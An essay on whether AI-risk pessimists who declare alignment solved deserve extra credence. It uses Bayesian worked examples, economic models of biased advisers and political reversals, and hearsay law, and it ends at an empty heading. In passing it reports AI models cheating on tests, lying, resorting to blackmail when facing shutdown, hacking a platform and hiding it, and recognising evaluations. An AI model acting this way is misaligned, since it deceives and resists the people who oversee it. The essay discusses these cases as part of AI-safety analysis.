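# Whether longtime AI risk pessimists declaring alignment solved would carry special evidential weight

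## What it would mean for an AI risk pessimist to declare alignment solved

A small number of researchers have argued for years, a few of them for two decades, that people may lose control of advanced AI and that everyone could die as a result. If one of them announced that the problem was solved, many people would take it more seriously than the same claim from an AI company, which has a product to sell, or from an optimist, who would probably have said something similar a year earlier. The pessimist would be risking a reputation built on the opposite view, and people seldom do that without a reason. It is less clear whether the reason has to be a good one, and much depends on exactly what the pessimist has declared.

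### Alignment and p(doom)

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. In his notes to an interview with Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Most of the difficulty lies with such systems, because people can check a weaker system's work by reading it but need another way to judge work they don't understand.

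P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions vary between speakers, so the figures are hard to compare. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI: a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, in April 2024, a figure above 50% for "the existential threat", with no timeframe. Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50%, but only if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 survey of the mood among researchers, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy spending on safety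 could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%.

A pessimist who declares alignment solved is stating publicly that alignment no longer poses a serious risk, including for systems more capable than people. This is different from a fall in p(doom), which can happen because a treaty seems more likely or because progress slows, even if alignment is as hard as before. A person's p(doom) can also stay high after a technical success, since a perfectly obedient system would obey someone who wanted to do harm.

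### Four statements that are easily confused

People who sound reassuring about alignment may be claiming that today's models behave well, that the problem looks solvable, that current methods will probably be enough, or that the problem is solved for systems more capable than people. Only the last claim amounts to declaring alignment solved.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI developer Anthropic, thinks well of today's models but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would probably choose the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human, though he thinks it close. He wrote this in November 2025, and there have been worse signs since. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform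 Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI later that year scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who doubts that alignment is possible, approved of the decision. Researchers also disagree about how far a model's good behavior is evidence about its successors. This was one of the main points that divided the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in a November 2026 conversation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

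In a January 2026 post titled *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued carefully that alignment looks solvable. The newest models had alarmed him in early 2025. Developers were training them with much more reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful outcomes), and some of the models cheated on tests, lied, or resorted to blackmail in experiments where they faced being switched off. Leike wrote an internal memo about this, which he now says aged badly.

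Leike drew most of his reassurance from automated auditing. Researchers give one AI, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as one in which the tested model will soon be shut down and can prevent this only by harming people. The auditor tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a separate AI grades the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one troublesome class of behaviour. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. A model may behave better because it has recognised the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had encouraged such recognition, and the resulting model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he does not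 vouch for other companies' models.

None of that extends to systems more capable than people, as Leike acknowledges. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. His plan for the harder case is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, make sure it is trustworthy, and let it work out how to align superintelligence. One reader objected beneath the post that a field staffed by copies of one model, or by a few closely related models, would make the same subtle mistakes everywhere, with no independent group to catch them. Leike does not claim to have shown that the plan works, and he says that alignment being solvable does not mean it has been solved.

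The post also doesn't contradict Leike's earlier public position, so it isn't a reversal. He first wrote about his optimism in 2022, and by January 2026 he was somewhat more optimistic than he had ever been, based on evidence that his own team had gathered. That evidence may be perfectly good, but the post lacks the special weight that a pessimist's reversal is supposed to carry.

A few people go further and expect present methods to suffice. The clearest example is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who told Transformer that he quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. This is a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet, and other experienced people disagree with it. Patel summarises Christiano as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Greenblatt expects many methods to break once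 models far exceed human ability.

Even sympathetic writers find it unclear what counts as solving alignment. Joe Carlsmith tried to define it in his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. Part of his answer is that people must be able to get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents themselves. By that standard, a government that kept everyone safe by banning such agents would have avoided the problem without solving it. Someone else might call that outcome "solved", or use the word for a chatbot that never lies, so listeners have to find out which systems a pessimist means before giving the declaration any weight.

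### Who the longtime pessimists are

A pessimist here is someone who has said publicly for years that misaligned AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the clearest cases. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has warned about powerful AI for two decades. When he first met one reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%, according to *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article. Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president. Gioino reports that Soares told an interviewer in 2026 that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. In 2025 the two men published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would make it hard for them to change their position quietly.

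Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has softened his position. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) wrote in September that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. A month later he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%, but insisted that this outcome is not inevitable. Yudkowsky published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's first anniversary in September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's incidents and asked readers for help. Their objection extends beyond reckless companies. MIRI (2025) holds that even if every country banned frontier AI except for one project under tight international control, by far the most likely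 result would still be that everyone dies.

A larger group became publicly worried only around 2023. Hinton left Google that year to speak about the danger, Yoshua Bengio began to campaign at about the same time, and more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their concern may be just as well founded, but they would lose less by withdrawing it. Hinton's reputation comes from decades of work on neural networks and would survive a second change of mind about AI risk much as it survived the first, while Yudkowsky's comes largely from his warnings. However, Hinton has shown that he will change his mind in public when persuaded, and Yudkowsky and Soares have yet to show that on this subject.

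### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explains why the sort of evidence that encouraged Leike does not persuade him. He argues that people can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. Any theory of how to survive a stronger AI has to carry over from those experiments to a situation that differs in the respect that matters, because the stronger AI could succeed if it turned on people and, if it reasons well, would know that. In his view, if the theory fails, nobody will be left to correct it. He compares relying on such experiments to lending a man ten dollars to learn whether he can be trusted with a billion.

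Yudkowsky uses engineering cases to argue that such gaps catch out even careful people. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapours had built up in its feed lines. No ground test had reproduced its eleven-month flight, though the engineers knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. On the Viking 1 Mars lander, they could even correct mistakes by radio from Earth, until a software update in 1982 overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

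So no run of clean audits, however long, would lead him to declare alignment solved. He doesn't list what would. But the essay describes a competent engineer as starting with a design that established science already implies should work, for reasons people understand. This suggests that he would want an explanation of what goes on inside the models and why it stays safe as they grow. One commenter replied that the real disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. That complaint seems fair, because the space probes show that a gap between test and use can be fatal, but not how wide the gap is for AI.

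Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present no testable theory. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an annotated copy of their essay, replies that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor makes people less receptive to his arguments but doesn't make the arguments less relevant to reality. A participant in the discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describes him as "maximally pessimistic" about every technical approach, presumably for detailed reasons that he has not spelled out, so others cannot check them.

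The charge is not entirely fair, because Yudkowsky did name one event in advance. According to *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026), he had described an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as a dangerous threshold. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it on November 20, 2026. Snider sees the proof as good news, because a model that can do such work while behaving well on its own for weeks might also do alignment research. Still, Yudkowsky named an event that should increase fear, and he does not seem to have named one that would reduce it. Soares's hope is mainly political. He told his interviewer that the Hugging Face hack had encouraged him because it showed parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. If either man's p(doom) fell sharply, a treaty would be a more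 likely cause than a technical result.

By early December 2026, no leading longtime pessimist had declared alignment solved. It is unclear how much to read into this, because people who would hold out even after a real solution provide little evidence by holding out. The same stubbornness would make it startling if one of them did declare alignment solved, but how much the speaker would have to retract would depend on the wording. MIRI's warnings concern anything like current methods, so Yudkowsky could say that somebody had found a new method and retract very little. If he said that the ordinary methods of 2026 had been enough, he would have to retract much more, and it would be a true reversal of his position.

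### Three doubts about the speaker

A pessimist who gives something up by declaring alignment solved can still be wrong, and their circumstances may help explain the statement. The most obvious circumstance is employment. Many of the people best placed to judge whether alignment is solved work for the companies that build the most capable models, as do most of their colleagues. Such ties give listeners another possible explanation for good news, though people who have them don't always give good news. Christiano, for example, recently joined OpenAI's board and still warns of disaster.

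Declaring alignment solved could also raise a pessimist's status, and some pessimists might gain more than they lost. A well-known doomsayer who changed sides would get a great deal of attention, and perhaps a welcome from people with more money and influence than their old allies.

The remaining doubt concerns belief drift, a change of view over time that does not come from new evidence on the question. It can happen without any bad motive, and something like it has already happened to the public. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how the alarm of a few years ago faded once people began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Nobody had solved alignment in the meantime. Pessimists use the same tools and live among the same people, so one whose fear had faded in this way could sincerely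 report the change as a conclusion about alignment.

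## Why a statement against one's own past position can be strong evidence

A statement is good evidence for a claim if the speaker would be much more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the statement gives a listener no information about the claim, however sincere it sounds. Under Bayes' rule, the listener updates by multiplying their prior odds on the claim by this ratio.

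### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is solved, which is odds of 1 to 9. An optimist then announces that it is solved. Suppose the optimist would have a 90% chance of saying this if it were true and, being hopeful, a 50% chance if it were false. The announcement is then 1.8 times as likely if alignment is solved as if it isn't. Multiplying the listener's odds by 1.8 gives 1.8 to 9, or a probability of about 17%.

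Now suppose the announcement comes from a pessimist. Pessimists are slow to concede, so this one would have only a 0.4 chance of making it if alignment were solved, and a 0.02 chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 9 and the listener's probability that alignment is solved from 10% to 69%.

In this example the pessimist is worse than the optimist at recognising a solution, so the whole advantage comes from the low false-reversal rate, the probability that a pessimist declares alignment solved when it is not. If that rate is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the ratio falls to 4 and the listener's confidence that alignment is solved reaches only 31%. The pessimist's skill cannot make up for a high rate. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the false-reversal rate. At a rate of 0.10, even a pessimist who was certain to recognise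 a solution could raise the listener's confidence to no more than 53%. Most disagreements about how far to trust a convert are about this rate, which is hard to estimate because false reversals are rare by definition.

Silence is also evidence. A pessimist who has not reversed had a 0.6 chance of keeping quiet if alignment was solved and a 0.98 chance if it was not. The ratio is 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61, which lowers the listener's estimate from 10% to about 6%. The effect is small because this pessimist would probably keep quiet even if alignment was solved. For a more stubborn person, who would declare alignment solved with probability 0.05 if it were true and 0.001 if it were false, a declaration has a ratio of 50 and raises the estimate to 85%, while silence leaves it at nearly 10%. Yudkowsky is probably closer to this second kind of pessimist. Anyone who arrives at 10% today has probably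 already taken into account that the pessimists are still worried, and should not lower the estimate again for their silence.

A pessimist's silence is also hard to interpret. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled a decision maker who chooses among advisers with the same goals but different beliefs about the facts. In their model, an adviser whose opinion is further from the decision maker's has more reason to look for evidence, but passes on less of what turns up. They find that the decision maker should still pick an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. If pessimists behave like this, an audience can expect them to have searched hard, but can't tell whether a quiet pessimist found nothing reassuring or found something and didn't mention it.

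### Twenty pessimists and one convert

In practice, people hear about whichever pessimist happens to reverse, not one they had in mind beforehand as in the example so far. Suppose there are 20 pessimists, each deciding independently with the probabilities above (0.4 and 0.02). If alignment is not solved, the chance that at least one wrongly says it is comes to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If it is solved, at least one is almost certain to say so. The news that "a pessimist has reversed" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 3, and raises the listener's probability that alignment is solved from 10% to 25%. The ratio would have been 20 if the listener had chosen one pessimist in advance and waited for that person's verdict, although a headline would look much the same in both cases.

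The listener usually knows something about the others as well, and this matters even more.

| Pessimists out of 20 who declare alignment solved | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 4 | 62 | 87% |

If only one of 20 longtime pessimists says alignment is solved, that is strong evidence that it isn't, because about eight should have said so if it were. Three pessimists saying so would provide about as much evidence for it as one optimist would.

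These figures shouldn't be taken literally. The top row implies that if 20 pessimists stay silent, the odds against a solution are more than 100,000 to 1, which is absurd. The calculation multiplies 20 separate ratios together, as if each pessimist had studied the matter alone. Real pessimists read the same authors, go to the same meetings and sometimes work in the same office. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. One commenter replied that Soares, another capable researcher, had reached much the same conclusions. A second commenter answered that this wasn't much independent evidence, because somebody who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to become director of MIRI. The first commenter had a fair point about Soares's ability, but the second commenter's objection applies however able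 he is.

If all 19 holdouts take their view from one leader, they count as one holdout. The ratio is then 20 × 0.61, or about 12, and the listener's belief rises to 58%. If instead 15 of the 20 pessimists would never concede, their silence is not evidence, which leaves one convert and four holdouts who might have spoken. The ratio is then 2.8, and the listener's belief reaches 24%. One convert and 19 holdouts can therefore justify a belief of 0.02%, 24% or 58%, depending only on how the holdouts formed their views.

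Reversals also carry less weight when they are not independent. If four pessimists change their minds because of the same demonstration or the same trusted colleague, any error in that source will have misled all four, so together they should count for little more than one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, worried about people deferring to others who are themselves deferring. A listener can guard against this by asking what each person has examined. A holdout who has gone through the convert's reasons and can explain what is wrong with them should count for much more than one who has not read them.

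### Cost, surprise and a demanding standard

A pessimist might be unlikely to falsely declare alignment solved because reversing would damage them personally or professionally, because it goes against their known leaning, or because they demand a lot of proof. People tend to confuse these reasons, but any one can apply without the others.

A longtime pessimist who stands to lose friends, donors and a reputation by declaring alignment solved will not do so on a whim, and has a reason to check first. However, they would lose just as much at the time if they were honestly mistaken as if they were right. If the prospect of these losses deters true and false announcements equally, both become rarer and the ratio between them stays the same. An announcement is stronger evidence when false ones carry a heavier penalty. Normally they do, because the truth comes out and the person who got it wrong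 looks foolish. That penalty may not apply here, because if a pessimist vouches for a superintelligence that then kills everyone, nobody will be left to hold the mistake against them.

Surprise is less straightforward, because a surprising statement can also make its speaker look unreliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people did react this way. It also describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose the listener gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and the source a 50% chance of being reliable. After the source asserts the claim, the listener's confidence in it should rise to 25%, but their confidence that the source is reliable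 should fall to 17%.

Unreliable pessimists, though, typically err by predicting doom whatever the evidence, not by answering at random. The model allows for this bias, so suppose that an unreliable pessimist would say "solved" only 4% of the time and everything else stays the same. The announcement then brings the listener's confidence in the claim to 74%, and trust in the speaker rises from 50% to 71%, because unreliable pessimists rarely say "solved". A statement can be surprising because it is implausible, which counts against the speaker, or because it runs against the speaker's usual errors, which counts in the speaker's favour. A longtime pessimist's declaration that alignment is solved would be surprising in both ways, so its weight depends on the listener being right about how that person tends to err.

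### Calvert's biased adviser

*The value of biased information*, by the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), gave the classic argument for consulting people who demand a lot of proof. Calvert assumed only that a decision maker wants the best outcome and receives imperfect advice. He showed that it is sometimes rational to seek advice with a known slant, even if it is no cheaper than neutral advice and has no value in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser with a known bias makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

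Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's idea into a game that is easy to solve. A leader is considering a project whose net benefit depends on a quantity that only the adviser knows. On the simplest scale, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The adviser has a leaning, *a*, that everybody knows, and recommends the project if the quantity plus *a* is above zero. An adviser with *a* = −0.8 dislikes the project so much that he says yes only if the quantity is above 0.8. The quantity averages (1 − *a*)/2 when the adviser says yes and −(1 + *a*)/2 when he says no.

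| Adviser | How often he says yes | Average value after a yes | Average value after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast (*a* = 0.8) | 90% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Neutral (*a* = 0) | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sceptic (*a* = −0.8) | 10% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

A sceptic's yes is the best news available, but a sceptic's no is such weak evidence that a leader who mildly favours the project will ignore it. If the leader's own leaning is 0.2, a no from any sceptic whose leaning, *a*, is below −0.6 won't change the decision. People who already like AI ignore a committed pessimist's warnings in much the same way, and by this logic they needn't be closed-minded to do so. But they ought to take notice if the pessimist ever declared alignment solved.

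The sceptic's advantage is limited to the rare cases where he says yes, so he is not necessarily the best adviser overall. With *a* = −0.8, he rejects every project whose value lies between 0 and 0.8, which includes most of the good ones. Letterie and Swank find, as Calvert did, that a leader who only wants to learn should choose an adviser with a leaning close to the leader's own, because that adviser says yes in exactly the cases where the leader would want to go ahead.

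The game also assumes that the adviser knows the true value, but a pessimist doesn't know how a superintelligence would behave. A demanding standard screens out weak evidence but is much less effective against misleading evidence that looks strong. Yudkowsky's warning about relying on experiments with weaker AIs applies to anyone who declares alignment solved, including him.

### Why it may take a Nixon to go to China

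Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism and then, as president, opened relations with communist China. In Israel, Menachem Begin spent ten years opposing land-for-peace deals, then gave up all of Sinai for peace with Egypt. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) argues that such cases arise because voters cannot see for themselves whether circumstances call for a new policy, so they try to infer it from what politicians propose and who proposes it.

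Cukierman and Tommasi had set out the mechanism in a 1995 draft. A party's preferred policy has three parts: its long-standing leaning, which everyone knows; the state of the world, which the governing party can observe and voters cannot; and the party's internal politics, which voters cannot observe either. When a party proposes something out of character, voters have to guess whether the world has changed or only the party has. Leaving aside the governing party's calculations about re-election, their best guess follows a simple rule:

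inferred change in the world = *k* × (proposal − known leaning)

Here *k* is the variance of the state of the world divided by the combined variance of the state of the world and internal politics. It is close to 1 if parties rarely shift for private reasons, and close to 0 if they do so all the time.

Suppose hawks are at +2 and doves at −2 on a scale of policies, a leader of each kind proposes the same generous peace deal, at −3, and *k* is one half. The dove has moved by only 1, so voters infer that the prospects for peace have improved by 0.5. The hawk has moved by 5, so they infer an improvement of 2.5, which makes the hawk's support for the deal five times as informative.

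The doubts about a pessimist enter the model through the term for internal politics. That term represents factions and deals for a politician, but for a pessimist it would represent belief drift, a new employer, new friends, or tiredness after years of bad news. If such private shifts vary three times as much as the state of the world, *k* falls from a half to a quarter, and the hawk's proposal now suggests an improvement of only 1.25. This is still more than the dove's proposal suggests, because both have shrunk in proportion. So if private causes affect converts and optimists equally, the convert's statement is still more informative than the optimist's, but both give the listener less information than before. If private causes affect converts more, the convert may lose even this relative advantage.

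The effect does not apply to every policy change. In the model, moderate right-wing policies are still more likely to come from right-wing parties, and only extreme ones come more often from the left. Margaret Thatcher's privatisations show that even large shifts sometimes come from the expected side. Cukierman and Tommasi (1997), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China*, conclude that reversals are infrequent because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances. The effect is more likely when the shift is large and seldom needed, the politician needs public support, and voters have to decide before they can see the results. A solution to alignment fits these conditions fairly well. It would be a large change, most people could not check it for themselves, and they would have to decide whether to rely on it before the most dangerous systems existed.

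One condition of Cukierman and Tommasi's argument fits AI pessimists badly. A governing party that makes a proposal commits itself, for example by sending a bill to the legislature, which they stress is different from mere talk. A pessimist who publishes an essay stakes only their reputation. Actions would be more convincing, such as closing an organisation that exists to warn people, returning its donations, or, in Soares's case, paying into a retirement account again.

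Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about information, where everyone might agree if they knew enough, from disputes about values, where agreement is impossible. Politicians know which kind they are facing and voters don't, so a right-wing president who supports a left-wing policy can show voters that the facts support it. Whether a superintelligence would do as people intend is mostly a matter of fact. Whether the remaining risk is "serious" is partly a matter of values, since two people who both put it at 2% may disagree about whether that is acceptable. A pessimist might shift from the factual question to the question of values without noticing, perhaps after becoming more hopeful about what AI could do for medicine. Their statement would then sound like a finding about machines but would reflect how much risk they were now prepared to take.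 It would help if converts gave their probabilities before and after, and their reasons for changing their minds.

### What happens when audiences reward converts

If an audience gives converts extra credit, people have a reason to convert or to pretend they have. Cukierman and Tommasi identify conditions under which a party's electoral prospects improve as its proposals become more out of character, so a politician who understood this might make such a proposal to win votes. In Letterie and Swank's game, a leader who needs to persuade a doubtful parliament picks an adviser closer to the doubters than the leader would otherwise choose, because an enthusiast's approval would not persuade them. If the typical member of parliament leans against the project by 0.7, only an adviser who leans against it by at least 0.4 can win that member over.

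A company that wanted to convince regulators that its AI was safe would be in the same position, and would do better with a former critic than with its own chief scientist. In Letterie and Swank's game, this does no harm because the adviser still says what he believes and everybody knows how sceptical he is. Outside the game, the company can talk to 20 critics and publicise the only one it persuades. If alignment were unsolved, the chance that at least one of the 20 would declare it solved would be 33%, but the audience would probably treat the announcement as if its chance were 2%, the figure for a single critic.

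It is easy to pose as a former doomsayer, because many people in technology can find an old worried post of theirs. Suppose that one in ten self-described longtime pessimists is really an optimist who announces solutions as freely as the optimist in the worked example. The chance of a "solved" announcement across the group is then 0.45 if alignment is solved and 0.068 if it is not. The ratio drops from 20 to 6.6, and the listener's probability that alignment is solved rises to only 42% instead of 69%. A few impostors weaken the evidence this much because they make false announcements 25 times as often as real pessimists do. If half are posing, the ratio is 2.5 and the probability reaches only 22%. Listeners can easily catch impostors by looking for the years of dated, public statements that a real pessimist has.

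Rewards also affect real pessimists, and no record can rule this out. Someone who is wavering because the evidence is plausible on both sides may, without any dishonesty, find it easier to choose the side that brings invitations. This would raise the false-reversal rate, and a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is enough to remove most of the convert's advantage. Pessimists who recant may also lose their friends, which discourages reversals. But this pressure suppresses true reversals along with false ones, so it makes silence harder to interpret without necessarily making the reversals that do occur more trustworthy.

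### The objection that a convert has already judged badly

Someone who reverses their position asks people to trust the same judgement that they say was wrong before. It seems odd to give them extra credit for having made a serious mistake.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the pessimist is retracting. He might say that the danger was real and researchers have now fixed it, or that he overstated it all along. Both statements imply that the world can stop worrying, but only the second counts against his past judgement of the danger. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation has nothing to take back when the operation works. But a pessimist who says he overstated the danger has certainly been badly wrong at least once, either in his old warnings or in his retraction.

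A p(doom) of 99% is partly a forecast that nobody will find a solution and use it in time, so a pessimist who held that figure and now reports a solution must admit to having been too gloomy about other people's chances. That is a smaller error than having believed in a danger that didn't exist, and it is weaker evidence about whether the pessimist can recognise a solution.

A pessimist who declares alignment solved could mean either that researchers fixed the problem or that the pessimist had overstated the danger. Saying that researchers fixed it protects the speaker's reputation, so the statement gains less credibility from going against the speaker's interest. A pessimist who had privately concluded that the danger was overstated would also be tempted to say this instead. Admitting to having overstated the danger harms the speaker's reputation and so seems more sincere, but it gives listeners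 a reason to doubt the judgement behind the admission. Listeners can test the claim of a fix by asking what fixed the problem, when it did so, and why the speaker would still have expected disaster the day before. If the answers are vague, the speaker has probably changed their view of the danger rather than found a solution.

Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gave the most detailed answer to how much an admitted error should count in Yudkowsky's case. He lists several of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, and human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power, but progress since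 then has taken enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel thinks these predictions show a habit of dramatic overconfidence, and concludes that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other clever people who have long studied the subject.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose the examples because they were unflattering. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion, though he stood by the charge of overconfidence. His critics thought it unfair to bring up opinions that Yudkowsky held at 20 and had since disowned. In reply, Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but argued that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people without a mixed record have mostly never said anything risky. He would correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence and then give the corrected views a good deal of weight.

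For a declaration that alignment is solved, the direction of the past errors matters more than their number. If Yudkowsky erred only by being too pessimistic, even a poor record would make such an announcement from him more credible, because an unreliable pessimist's errors seldom produce good news. The nanotechnology forecast fits this pattern, but in the forecast about building an AI by 2010 he was too optimistic about his own technical project. Garfinkel also quotes a promise in the 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky's institute was developing, that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. This kind of error could produce a false announcement. These examples are old, and Yudkowsky has since written about what was wrong with his early plans, mainly that they ignored how hard alignment would be. Even so, he would be more believable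 if he declared that somebody else had solved alignment than if he said he had solved it himself.

The commenters also argued about whether disowning a mistake makes up for it. One said that a person can disavow an old opinion but cannot erase the failed prediction from the record. Another replied that someone who visibly learns from a failed forecast is less likely to repeat the mistake, and that this should count in their favour. I think the record suggests that both are right, because a failed forecast shows how someone used to reason and their response to it shows whether they still reason that way.

 

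Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had publicly dismissed worries about AI, came to share them and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive and what he had learned. Garfinkel counts this as evidence that Karnofsky will show good judgement in future, and so as a reason to trust him more. Garfinkel also remarks that people who adopt a pioneer's view have shown some open-mindedness, while the pioneer has had less occasion to. A pioneer who reversed would also show open-mindedness, especially by explaining, as Karnofsky did, which steps in the old reasoning had failed and how an outsider could check the new ones.

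## How courts treat admissions and withdrawn testimony

A pessimist who declared alignment solved would be making an admission against their own interests and retracting years of earlier statements. American courts often have to judge both kinds of statement. A special rule allows such admissions as evidence, but courts are deeply suspicious of witnesses who withdraw their testimony.

### Statements against interest

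Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude it because the speaker may have lied, misperceived or misremembered, and the other side cannot cross-examine them. One exception covers statements against interest, which could harm the person who made them. In the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* allows a court to admit a statement that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made only if they believed it. The statement must have gone strongly against the speaker's property or financial interests, undermined a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution. If one side in a criminal case offers a statement that could get the speaker prosecuted, other circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy. Some judges used to ignore independent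 evidence when deciding this, but since December 2024 they have had to consider evidence for and against the statement.

Read strictly, this exception doesn't cover reputation or friendship, which are most of what a pessimist stands to lose. It also applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify. A pessimist who declares alignment solved will probably give interviews, so listeners can question them and needn't rely only on the fact that they stand to lose by saying it.

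The U.S. Supreme Court set a further limit on the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped a rental car driven by Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris admitted carrying the drugs but said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. He also said he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster, but admitted he had made that part up when a federal agent began to arrange a trap there. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent repeated Harris's account in court, and Williamson was convicted.

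The justices sent the case back, holding that the exception covers only the individual remarks that hurt the speaker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that a lie works better when the liar also says true things, particularly things that listeners readily believe because they damage the speaker. Harris gave up his only real defence when he admitted knowing about the cocaine, but he gave up very little by saying it was Williamson's. He may have hoped for a shorter sentence, which minor players often get for helping to catch major ones.

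Suppose a pessimist announces that he was wrong to expect disaster and that a technique from a particular company has solved alignment. He adds that his own warnings spurred the company to find it, and that governments can now let companies build superintelligence. Only the admission of error is clearly against his interest. The claim about his warnings flatters him. Listeners care most about the claim that the technique works, but making it may not hurt him, and may even profit him if he has ties to the company. By the reasoning in *Williamson*, the embarrassing confession should not make listeners readier to believe his claim about the technique.

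How much a remark damages the speaker also depends on who makes it. O'Connor's example was "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment", which may not confess to any crime but is very damaging if it leads the police to a murder weapon. Similarly, most people could cite a model's passing every audit as proof of safety without contradicting their earlier views, but Yudkowsky would have to abandon his argument that tests on weaker AIs cannot settle the question of safety.

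Four justices would have excluded everything Harris said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the police had caught him red-handed, so his admissions added little to the case against him, and he had used them to shift the blame. A pessimist whose predictions had already failed in public would likewise concede little by admitting error, and the admission would mean more from someone who was not under such pressure.

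### Confessions by innocent people

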